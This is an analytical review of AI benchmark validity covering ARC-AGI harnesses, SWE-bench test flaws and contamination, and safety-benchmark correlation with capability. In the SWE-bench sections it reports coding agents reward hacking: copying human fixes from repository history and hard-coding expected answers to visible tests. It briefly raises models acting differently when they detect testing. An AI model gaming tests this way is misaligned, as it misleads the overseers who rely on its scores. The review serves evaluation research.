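The human figure is less certain than the others because the researchers could not classify 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids. Leaving those rules out raises the figure to 9%. In the unlikely case that all of them were unintended or incorrect, the figure would be 26%, about the same as o3's. People also could not have used the digits, because they never saw them. Beger and colleagues accept that people might take similar shortcuts if given text.

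A model could also find an answer one way and then describe a different rule that fits it. The researchers found that over 90% of grids matched their stated rules, which makes the rules reasonable evidence but doesn't rule this out. When they ran 48 items three times each, the rule stayed in the same category for only a little over half of the items, so a stated rule is better evidence about one attempt than about a fixed strategy.

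Unintended rules generalise worse than intended ones. The shares that Beger and colleagues report for o3 with text together imply that its grid was right about 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule, but only about 55% of the time when it stated an unintended rule that fitted the examples. The ordinary score, which is based on the grid, therefore already penalises o3 in nearly half the cases where it states such an unintended rule.

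Other unintended rules can give the right answer on every test grid in a task. In one task, the solver has to identify the bottom shape in a pile of overlapping shapes. Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This rule worked on every test grid, but would fail if a shape higher in the pile were thinner.

### The right rule and the wrong grid

When the models received pictures instead of text, the error was in the opposite direction, because they stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. In the table, the figures for intended rules with text combine the reported shares for correct and incorrect grids.

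| With Python | Text, correct grid | Text, intended rule | Picture, correct grid | Picture, intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

When o3 had to work from pictures, its rate of producing correct grids fell by 46 points, but its rate of finding the intended rules fell by only 17. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put objects slightly out of place, and the researchers found visual errors in 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's. Giving o3 Python, which let it use image-analysis software, raised its accuracy on pictures from 5.6% to 29.2%.

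If the test is meant to measure abstract reasoning, the picture score understates what o3 can do. The score is fair as a measure of solving visual puzzles from start to finish, because that includes reading the picture and producing the grid.

Claude's text score was too low because it sometimes wrote the right grid in the wrong format, for example with commas between the rows. Accepting these answers raises its score from 55.0% to 59.2% with Python, and from 60.2% to 72.5% without it.

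### A small network trained only on ARC

A system may not need language or broad knowledge to do well on the first version of ARC-AGI. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) treated each task as turning one image into another. Their network has 18 million parameters, compared with 671 billion for the language model DeepSeek-R1. They trained it only on ARC material, using the 400 public training tasks and 1,000 extra example pairs per task from another program, about 400,000 pairs in all. During training, they placed each grid at random positions and sizes on a larger canvas so that the network would learn that moving or enlarging a shape does not change the rule.

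For each new task, the network trained further for about 70 seconds on that task's two to four examples, along with rotated, mirrored and recoloured copies. It then answered 510 shifted and resized versions of the test grid, and the two most common answers became its two permitted guesses.

The single network scored 54.5%, and a combination of several networks scored 60.4%, about the same as the average person's 60.2%. The best human score was 98%. Without the 400 training tasks, the single network scored 26.4% by learning from each new task's examples alone. Building in assumptions about two-dimensional images, such as that position and size don't matter, added 27.7 points.

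The blogger shash42, in *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, concludes that the first version "didn't really need reasoning". Hu and colleagues conclude instead that abstraction can emerge from learning on images without language. The network solved tasks whose rules were new to it, so it had not just memorised answers. But Chollet's definition concerns how efficiently a system learns, and this network needed 400,000 practice pairs to learn a skill limited to such grids. A score of 54.5% is therefore weak evidence of a general ability to learn, though this does not show that o3 reached its score in the same way.

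The network scored only 8.3% on the second version, while GPT-5 fell from 44.0% on the first version to 1.9% on the second. The second version was much harder for nearly every system at the time, so the network's low score is not good evidence that it had learned something narrower than the language models had.

### Familiarity with the format

Large language models may also have been trained on tasks like those in ARC-AGI. The ARC Prize Foundation noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct ARC colour code in its reasoning, writing "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", although the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the code. The foundation believes that models' training has densely covered the first two versions of the benchmark, "either incidentally or intentionally". A developer could have a model generate and solve millions of similar tasks, check the answers and train the model on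 the successful reasoning. A new test task would then be so similar to a training task that the model would hardly have to adapt.

The colour code shows that Gemini knew the format, but not how much this raised its score. Beger and colleagues have preliminary evidence on the size of the effect for another model, GPT-5.2. They gave it the public test tasks with each digit replaced by a symbol such as "!" or "?", which leaves the rules unchanged. Its accuracy fell from 77.2% and 80.8% in two runs to 63.2% and 67.1% on the first version of ARC-AGI, and from about 23% to about 15% on the second.

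They infer that GPT-5.2 had overfitted to the digits. The symbols might also be harder for a language model to process for reasons unrelated to ARC. Making the same replacement in an unfamiliar kind of puzzle would help distinguish these explanations. GPT-5.2 kept most of its accuracy on the first version after the replacement, so familiarity with the digits cannot explain its whole score.

### From grids to games

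ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but combined several steps in each rule. An average task takes people about 300 seconds, compared with 30 in the first version. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the pairs of grids with small games, such as a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what the player should have learned in the earlier ones.

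The technical report names four abilities that the games should test: exploring, building a model of how the game works, setting goals, and planning. It measures efficiency by counting moves. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the score for a completed level is

min[1, (h/a)²],

where a is the number of actions the model takes and h is a human baseline. At launch, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 gets 1%. Reasoning between actions is free. Because of the square, a total of 62.7% could come from finishing every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, or from finishing some levels efficiently and failing the rest.

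People could solve all the games, but every leading model scored below 1% in March.

### Two scores on the same day

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the new model's best score on games that are not public was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. The table gives the scores and the cost of each run, rounded to the nearest $100.

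| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The harnesses differ in what the model keeps from one request to the next. In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and, when the conversation grows long, replaces the older part with a compressed version, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

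OpenAI had already tested these features on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and compacting the record raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while Sol produced about a sixth as much output.

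The results for Astra also show that the harness can matter more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. TNW also criticises a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. In that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

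### Is memory part of the ability?

In OpenAI's announcement of Astra, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation calls it the best model the foundation has tested, but this doesn't establish which of the two scores better reflects its ability. ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the fair comparison between models because every company's model gets the same minimal interface. That interface provides all the information needed to solve the games, and ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve them with it. On this view, deciding what to write down is part of the ability being tested, so a model that keeps poor notes deserves a lower score.

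ARC Prize's own descriptions leave unclear whether memory is part of the ability the games are meant to measure. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), published before the games came out, lists memory among the new capabilities they would require, but the later technical report does not include it among its four abilities.

OpenAI regards memory management as equipment. It trains and deploys its models with their earlier reasoning still available. Without that reasoning, Sol had to work out the game again at every move, while the human players kept their train of thought between moves. If OpenAI is right, the Standard score partly reflects poor elicitation.

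Chollet accepts some of this. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allows general settings available to every customer. He acknowledges "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but considers it acceptable if they report the settings and costs. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from both harnesses.

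The adapter preserves only what the model has already seen or worked out, so it adds no information about how to solve a game. The 99.9% score is therefore good evidence that Astra can learn games of this kind when it has its usual memory. The Standard score is more useful for comparing models that must rely on written notes, but the shared interface puts a model trained to rely on its retained reasoning at a greater disadvantage than one trained to write everything down.

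The distinction may also be temporary. shash42 argues that developers can train a model to behave by default as it does with a better prompt, so a benchmark that is hard only without that prompt will soon stop being hard.

### When the harness supplies a method

Some harnesses do more than preserve memory. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-designed harness, but 0% on an unfamiliar game. The designers had evidently built much of the solution to the first game into the harness, and it did not transfer to the second.

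*Schema* (2026) describes a more general method. The model writes a program that represents the game's rules, checks it and uses it to plan. On the 25 public games, this raised scores from 1.2–20.2% to 86.1–99.2%, depending on the model and settings. With a prose description instead of a program, the score was 58.8%. *Schema* concludes that the models had the ability to understand unfamiliar environments but needed the right harness to use their knowledge.

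This is convincing for the model and harness together, but less clear for the model alone, because the researchers supplied the strategy of writing and checking a program. Whether supplying it counts as elicitation depends on whether the capability includes choosing a strategy, as Chollet's definition of intelligence seems to require.

### How Astra plays

Astra also developed its own methods. ARC Prize found that its notes recorded objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a compact notation it made up as it went along. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 were the colours of two mechanisms. In a separate harness that let it run code, Astra wrote programs for individual games. For the maze with guards, it first wrote a pathfinding program, then added others for combat and for predicting the patrols.

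These notes resemble the stated rules in the ConceptARC experiment, and they suggest that Astra was tracking how the games work. ARC Prize gives examples but doesn't report how often the notes matched the designers' rules.

On 96% of levels, Astra in the adapter at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median person who finished the level, and it used 51.7% fewer on average. This rules out blind trial and error, but Astra may have practised on many similar games, which would also reduce the number of actions. Practice cannot explain the difference between the two harnesses, though, because the same model played in both.

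Leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out the mechanics, although ARC Prize had expected them to need many more moves even when they succeeded. Much of the score Astra lost in the Standard harness may therefore come from levels it never worked out. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

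People also bring prior knowledge to these games. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) recorded people thinking aloud as they played, and found that both people and language models guess some mechanisms from familiar ideas before seeing them work. It suggests building games that contradict such expectations. If objects fell upwards, for example, the extra moves a player needed would indicate how much the player had relied on prior knowledge.

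## SWE-bench and the difference between passing tests and usable code

The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, but requests to fix software are often vague, and programmers can disagree about whether a fix is good enough. SWE-bench tests language models on real requests of this kind, and AI companies have used it and its successors as a standard measure of progress in programming. However, the score depends on automatic tests, which can reject a correct change or accept one that is incorrect or unfit to use.

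### From a bug report to a benchmark task

Open-source projects often keep their code on GitHub, a public website. Users report bugs or ask for features there by opening an issue. A developer with a solution submits a pull request, which contains the changed code (the patch) and often new tests. The project's maintainers then decide whether to merge it.

For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They also required at least one test to fail before the fix and pass after it. This left 2,294 tasks.

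In each task, the model receives the text of the issue and the code, averaging 438,000 lines, as it stood before the fix. It must write a patch without seeing the tests. The "fail-to-pass" tests then check whether the patch resolves the issue, and the "pass-to-pass" tests check whether it broke anything that worked before. The patch must pass all of them. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

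The developers wrote these tests to check their own fix, so some of the tests reject other correct fixes. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from the machine learning library scikit-learn. The issue was that a function ignored one of its settings. To pass, a patch had to display a warning that the setting was being phased out, in the exact words the developers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see.

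OpenAI therefore had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers checking each one. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded every task in which any developer reported a serious problem, 68.3% in total, and chose 500 of the rest for a set called SWE-bench Verified. The best score for OpenAI's GPT-4o was 33.2% on this set, compared with 16% on the original. Verified has a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so unfair tasks had probably lowered the model's original score.

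The screening focused on faults that make models look worse than they are. Its two main questions were about vague descriptions and tests that reject valid solutions, though developers could also add a comment if a test seemed easy to game.

### Wrong patches that pass

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original developers changed as part of their fix. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) took patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified from three coding agents, programs in which a language model edits files and runs commands. When they ran every test file in each project, 7.8% of the patches failed.

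To find errors that no existing test covered, the researchers then had a language model write new tests on which the agent's patch and the human patch gave different results. They found such differences for 29.6% of the patches. A difference is not always an error, because an issue may allow more than one behaviour. The researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand and found that 28.6% were certainly wrong. They estimate that wrong patches raised the agents' scores by about 6 percentage points.

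One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. With a certain setting switched off, SymPy failed to create a point with ordinary coordinates and gave an error saying that imaginary coordinates were not permitted. The human developers corrected the faulty check. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever the setting was off, which removed the false error but also let SymPy accept points that did have imaginary coordinates, a case that none of the benchmark's tests covered.

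Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, searched more aggressively for gaps in the tests. They had a language model write plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and write new tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading agents. The average score on SWE-bench Verified fell by 14.6 points. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

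New tests can also be unfair. Yu and colleagues checked all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 with new tests that accepted only behaviour specific to the human patch. They corrected these tests, and leaving out the 53 tasks still gives an average drop of 11.2 points. But some of the remaining tests are debatable. One task was to change how Django, a web framework, passes a password to a database program. Yu and colleagues added a test with a password that was not a text string, and 25 patches failed it. The issue, as they summarise it, does not mention such passwords. A careful programmer might have handled them anyway, but another reviewer could call this a hidden requirement. The true inflation for these agents may therefore be less than 14.6 points.

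### Patches that maintainers would merge

Even a correct patch may be unusable if it is hard to read or ignores the project's conventions. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study in which four active maintainers judged agents' patches as they would any other contribution. The maintainers came from three of the projects in Verified: scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 issues, written by five models, of which the oldest was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5.

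The maintainers were not told whether a person or a model had written a patch, which matters because reviewers may judge AI-written code more harshly. In a survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers were less willing to accept AI-written changes than human-written ones without further explanation, even when both had passed the automatic checks. METR's maintainers may still have recognised some patches by their style.

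Maintainers also disagree with one another and change their minds. To measure this, METR gave them 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged years before or at least in the past. They accepted only 68%. Let t be the share of a model's patches that pass the tests, m the share that pass the tests and that maintainers would also merge, and h the share of human patches that they would merge. METR compares t with

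m / h.

For example, if maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 0.34/0.68 = 50%. On average, the adjusted score was 24.2 percentage points lower than the test score, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. These gaps imply that about 58% of patches passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers would reject good AI patches as often as they rejected the human ones. It also relies on only 47 patches, which gives the 68% a standard error of about 7 points. The gap would be about 16 points if the true figure were 55% and about 30 points if it were 81%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty, but the gap remains substantial across this range. METR also found very similar results when it counted a patch as successful if the maintainer thought it was more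 than 80% of the way to being ready, a standard that about 85% of the human patches met.

The maintainers rejected patches for poor code quality, breaking other code and failing to fix the problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to do what the issue asked. With Claude Opus 4, many failures shifted from failed tests to poor code quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was considerably weaker than the Anthropic models. The gap varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

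METR has weaker evidence that progress is slower by the maintainers' standard. The adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 points a year less than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn, the merge rate rose faster than the test score.

METR does not claim that the models lacked the capability to write acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a maintainer comments on it. Better prompts might also have fixed many of the style problems. Poor elicitation is a reasonable explanation for the patches with those problems, but it doesn't explain why the tests passed patches that didn't fix the issue.

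Maintainers' decisions are not a perfect standard either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged fixes that coding agents had written to make programs faster. Nine produced no significant gain or made the program slower on its main workload. A patch can also stay unmerged for reasons unrelated to its quality. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026), which covers 8,106 pull requests, found that timing and the project's workflow were common causes, as were failing tests and incomplete fixes.

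### Correct patches that fail

By early 2026, scores on SWE-bench Verified were rising more slowly. The best had gone from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were the models' fault, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

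They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the description did not mention. For example, one set of tests for the code checker pylint loads a function called "get_annotation", so a patch that solves the problem but gives the function another name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features beyond those in the description. One SymPy task described one of three bugs that the developers had fixed together, but the tests checked all three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

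The 59.4% is a share of the 138 difficult problems, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500, though The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported it as a share of the whole benchmark. If all 82 were impossible and the rest were sound, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and the best models were already close to that.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) introduced this harder benchmark, which has 1,865 problems from 41 projects, including private code from start-ups. People added details to the descriptions so that each problem could be solved. GPT-5 had the best score at release, 23.3%. Within eight months, the best score on the 731 public tasks reached 80.3%.

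OpenAI then audited those tasks too. According to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the public set. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so some of those may be broken too.

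Some of the faults make the tasks too hard. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified a single space but whose hidden test required two. Weak tests make tasks too easy by letting incomplete fixes pass, and the engineers chose them as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, objects that the added details often specify far more of the original solution than a patch needs to pass the tests. A model given these details has less to work out, so the task measures how well it follows a specification more than how well it designs a fix.

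### Why METR found so few unfair tests

METR had assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had them review 31 failed patches covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. This number measures something different from the one in OpenAI's audit of Verified, which is why the two seem to contradict each other.

OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, where unfair tests should be most common. METR's failed patches came from a pilot and a later check, not a random sample. Finding one case in 27 issues is also statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

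OpenAI also counted a problem as flawed if its tests would reject correct solutions. METR required an actual patch that failed the tests but that a maintainer would still merge. A patch can be wrong even when the test is unfair, and a maintainer may reject a working patch because of its style. The models METR studied still made many ordinary mistakes, and its result suggests that unfair tests had little effect on their scores. As models improve, they solve most of the fair problems, and a larger share of their remaining failures comes from the unfair ones.

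### One score that is both too high and too low

A benchmark whose tests make both kinds of error can overrate weak models and underrate strong ones. Suppose that a model writes correct patches for a share c of the tasks, and that the tests reject a share r of correct patches and accept a share a of wrong ones. Its score is then

S = (1 − r)c + a(1 − c).

Datacurve, a company that makes a competing benchmark, audited Pro's tests and reported 8% false positives and 25% false negatives. If a and r have these values, the scores would be as follows.

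| Tasks the model really solves | Score |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% |
| 24% | 24.1% |
| 50% | 41.5% |
| 80% | 61.6% |
| 100% | 75.0% |

The score is too high for models below about 24%, because they write many wrong patches and some pass, and too low for models above that, because they write many correct patches and some fail. Differences between models also look smaller, because each extra point of ability adds only 0.67 points to the score.

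The best reported score on the public tasks, 80.3%, is higher than the maximum implied by the table. Datacurve's error rates may be too high for the benchmark as a whole, or they may vary between models. Strong models could be better at guessing what a hidden test requires, or they could have learned it in training.

### Signs that models had seen the answers

The issues, fixes and tests in Verified are all public, so they can easily end up in training data. In 2023 Jimenez and colleagues compared scores on issues from before 2023 with scores on later ones, and found little difference for most models. But the models solved under 5% of the tasks in each group, so the comparison could hardly have revealed much.

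OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests required a new option called "edit_only", which the task description did not specify. The model's written reasoning included the option and roughly which version of Django had introduced it. The model had evidently learned about the change from Django's release notes or a similar source.

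OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test whether GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorized the tasks. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the description, fix and tests, and 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized. A judge model rated how much specific information the other model produced, and for the strongest cases another judge checked that GPT-5's prompts had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced details of at least some tasks. Given little more than a task's identification number, Gemini produced details of both the description and the fix, including the exact line numbers.

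Some of OpenAI's published examples are more convincing than others. Claude's answer quoted a comment and several lines of code that the fix had deleted from the astronomy library Astropy, so they could have come from an old copy of the library rather than from the fix. GPT-5.2 had a hint that named the problem, which made part of the two-line solution easy to guess, though not the additional check for a missing password. Gemini's answer is the best evidence because it gave the exact line numbers of a change, which would be very hard to guess.

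These examples show that the models remembered some answers, but not how many points this added to their scores. OpenAI reports some evidence that models did better on problems they had seen. Researchers could measure the effect more directly by comparing scores on old and new problems of equal difficulty, as has been done with grade-school arithmetic.

Contamination also makes unfair tests harder to detect. A capable model that has never seen the pylint fix will probably choose a different name for the function and fail, while one that has seen it can supply the right name from memory. The Decoder notes that OpenAI may have had a strategic reason to abandon Verified, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better, but OpenAI's evidence also points to contamination in its own model.

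Pro's makers tried to prevent contamination by using private code and public code under licences that discourage companies from training on it. OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of memorisation in Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. But Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that the announcements of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both mention evidence of memorisation in footnotes to their Pro scores.

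### Agents that exploit the tests

An agent may be able to find an answer during the test instead of remembering it. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Pro's test environments included each project's complete history, which contained the human fix. According to a summary of a talk by AI Engineer (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 tried to recover a fix this way in 25% of examined attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 in 18%, Gemini models in about 1% and GPT models in none. These figures include tries that may have failed, and the summary doesn't give the number of cases behind each one.

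This fault is easy to repair. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that the research institute deletes all history after the issue and blocks network access when it runs the benchmark. If a model's score falls after these changes and nothing else differs, the lost points came from copied answers.

In other benchmarks, agents can see some of the tests and write code that passes them without solving the problem. *SpecBench* (2026) measures this behavior, called reward hacking, with 30 large programming tasks, from a simple file reader to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. In a database task, for example, the agent can see separate tests for selecting, joining and grouping data, but the hidden tests may require all three at once. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between their visible and hidden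 scores grew as the tasks became more complex. Some stored the expected answers to the visible tests in a table instead of writing the program.

Honest mistakes can also cause this kind of gap. A programmer may get each feature right but fail to make them work together. *Countdown-Code* (2026) therefore says that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of reward hacking. It counts a solution as reward hacking only if the code copies values from the visible tests or returns fixed answers designed to pass them.

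*EvilGenie* (2025) found reward hacking in all three commercial coding agents it examined, even on clearly stated problems. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones hacked less often. This could mean that they were more honest, or just that they could solve these problems and would still cheat on harder ones. *EvilGenie* does not rule out the second explanation.

### Newer models and replacement benchmarks

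METR's study includes no model newer than 2025, so the 24-point gap it found may not apply to the models of late 2026. Those models may write better code. Epoch also found that upgrading its harness in February 2026, after the runs that METR used, significantly raised scores on SWE-bench Verified. A higher score on Verified would not show that the gap had closed, and Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

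Researchers have not agreed on a successor. In June 2026 the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with Datacurve's DeepSWE in its index of coding agents, because some models had copied solutions from project histories. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex software, rose from 65 to 76 on the index and overtook Claude Opus 4.8, which had 73. GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the index's other tests. DeepSWE has different tasks as well as better safeguards against copying, so the change in ranking does not show how much copying had affected the earlier results.

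DeepSWE's tasks are also larger. Their reference solutions average 668 lines of code, compared with 120 for Pro, according to Datacurve. But larger or harder tasks do not necessarily have better tests. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 tasks from Pro, the average score fell by 16.5 points, slightly more than on Verified, although Pro was much harder for the agents.

The SWE-bench team has moved from single fixes to ProgramBench, which tests whether models can write useful software from scratch. It was released in May 2026 and is listed on SWE-bench's website. AI companies also report scores on private benchmarks, which reduces the risk that the answers leak. Ganhotra gives the example of OpenAI's "Expert-SWE", on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1%. OpenAI has not disclosed the tasks or how it checked them, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the tests are fairer than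 those in Verified and Pro.

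## Safety benchmarks, general capability and awareness of testing

AI companies also run safety benchmarks and use the results to decide whether to release a model. These test, for example, whether a model avoids falsehoods or refuses harmful requests. A safety score can rise just because models become more capable in general. It can also reflect only how a model behaves when it detects that it is being tested.

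### Safety scores that follow general capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely safety scores follow capability. To get one capability score per model, they collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled each benchmark to the same mean and spread. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. If B is the table of rescaled results, with a row for each model, and w is the list of weights, the capability scores are

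k = Bw.

This single number per model captured about 71% of the variation in the table.

For each safety benchmark, Ren and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the models' capability scores and their safety scores, reversing scales where necessary so that a higher score always meant safer. A correlation of 100% would mean that both scores put the models in the same order. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark with a similar correlation is hard to distinguish from another capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low.

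| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising strong models) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
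| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated attacks | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" for presenting ordinary capability gains as progress in safety.

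A benchmark's topic was a poor predictor of its correlation with general capability. BBQ, a test of social bias, has clear questions, which can be answered from the accompanying text, and ambiguous ones, which cannot. The correlation was 76.8% for the clear questions and −37.3% for the ambiguous ones. BBQ's makers included the clear questions for comparison, but Ren and colleagues report that developers such as Google DeepMind have cited scores on them as a safety result.

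### A measure of calibration that mostly measures accuracy

A test has discriminant validity if it does not merely track something that it is supposed to be distinct from. Calibration is a good example. A model is well calibrated if, for instance, it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Let q be the model's confidence in its answer and a the share of answers given with that confidence that are right. One measure is the root mean square (RMS) calibration error,

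√E[(a − q)²].

Another is the Brier score, which in a simplified form is

E[(a − q)²] + E[a(1 − a)].

Lower is better for both RMS calibration error and the Brier score. The first term of the Brier score is the square of the RMS error, but the second term depends only on how often the model is right at each confidence level. In a hypothetical example, one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, while another is always 99% confident but right only 90% of the time. The second model has a worse RMS error (0.09 against 0) but a better Brier score (about 0.10 against 0.24).

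| Illustrative figures | RMS calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% confident, 60% right | 0 | 0.240 |
| 99% confident, 90% right | 0.09 | 0.098 |

The overconfident model has the better Brier score because it makes fewer mistakes. Across the chat models that Ren and colleagues tested on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for the RMS error. The Brier score is still useful for comparing ways to calibrate a single model, because the model's accuracy then stays about the same.

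Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good, because random scores would also produce one. The figures are also imprecise because they cover only 26 models, so a true correlation of 60% could plausibly appear as 33%.

Ren and colleagues do not consider WMDP prone to safetywashing, because more capable models score worse on it. But a model's general capability predicts its WMDP score about as well as its TruthfulQA score, so WMDP's discriminant validity is no better. This is expected, because WMDP is a knowledge test with its scale reversed. WMDP is most useful for checking whether developers have removed dangerous knowledge from a particular model.

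### Can a property be real and still improve with capability?

A benchmark score can rise with general capability and still measure a real safety property, just as scales measure weight even though tall children tend to weigh more. A model that knows more may really repeat fewer misconceptions, and its users benefit whatever the reason. Ren and colleagues accept this, and argue that if a safety property improves as models grow, safety researchers should work on problems that growth will not solve. Their correlations are therefore better evidence about who deserves credit for a higher score than about whether the property exists.

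The correlations also do not show that capability caused the improvement, because developers of the most capable models may also do the most safety training. Safety training cannot easily explain the whole TruthfulQA result, since the correlation was still 69.7% among base models, which have not yet been trained as chatbots. A direct check would be to compare the safety scores of equally capable models and see whether the differences predict how the models behave in use.

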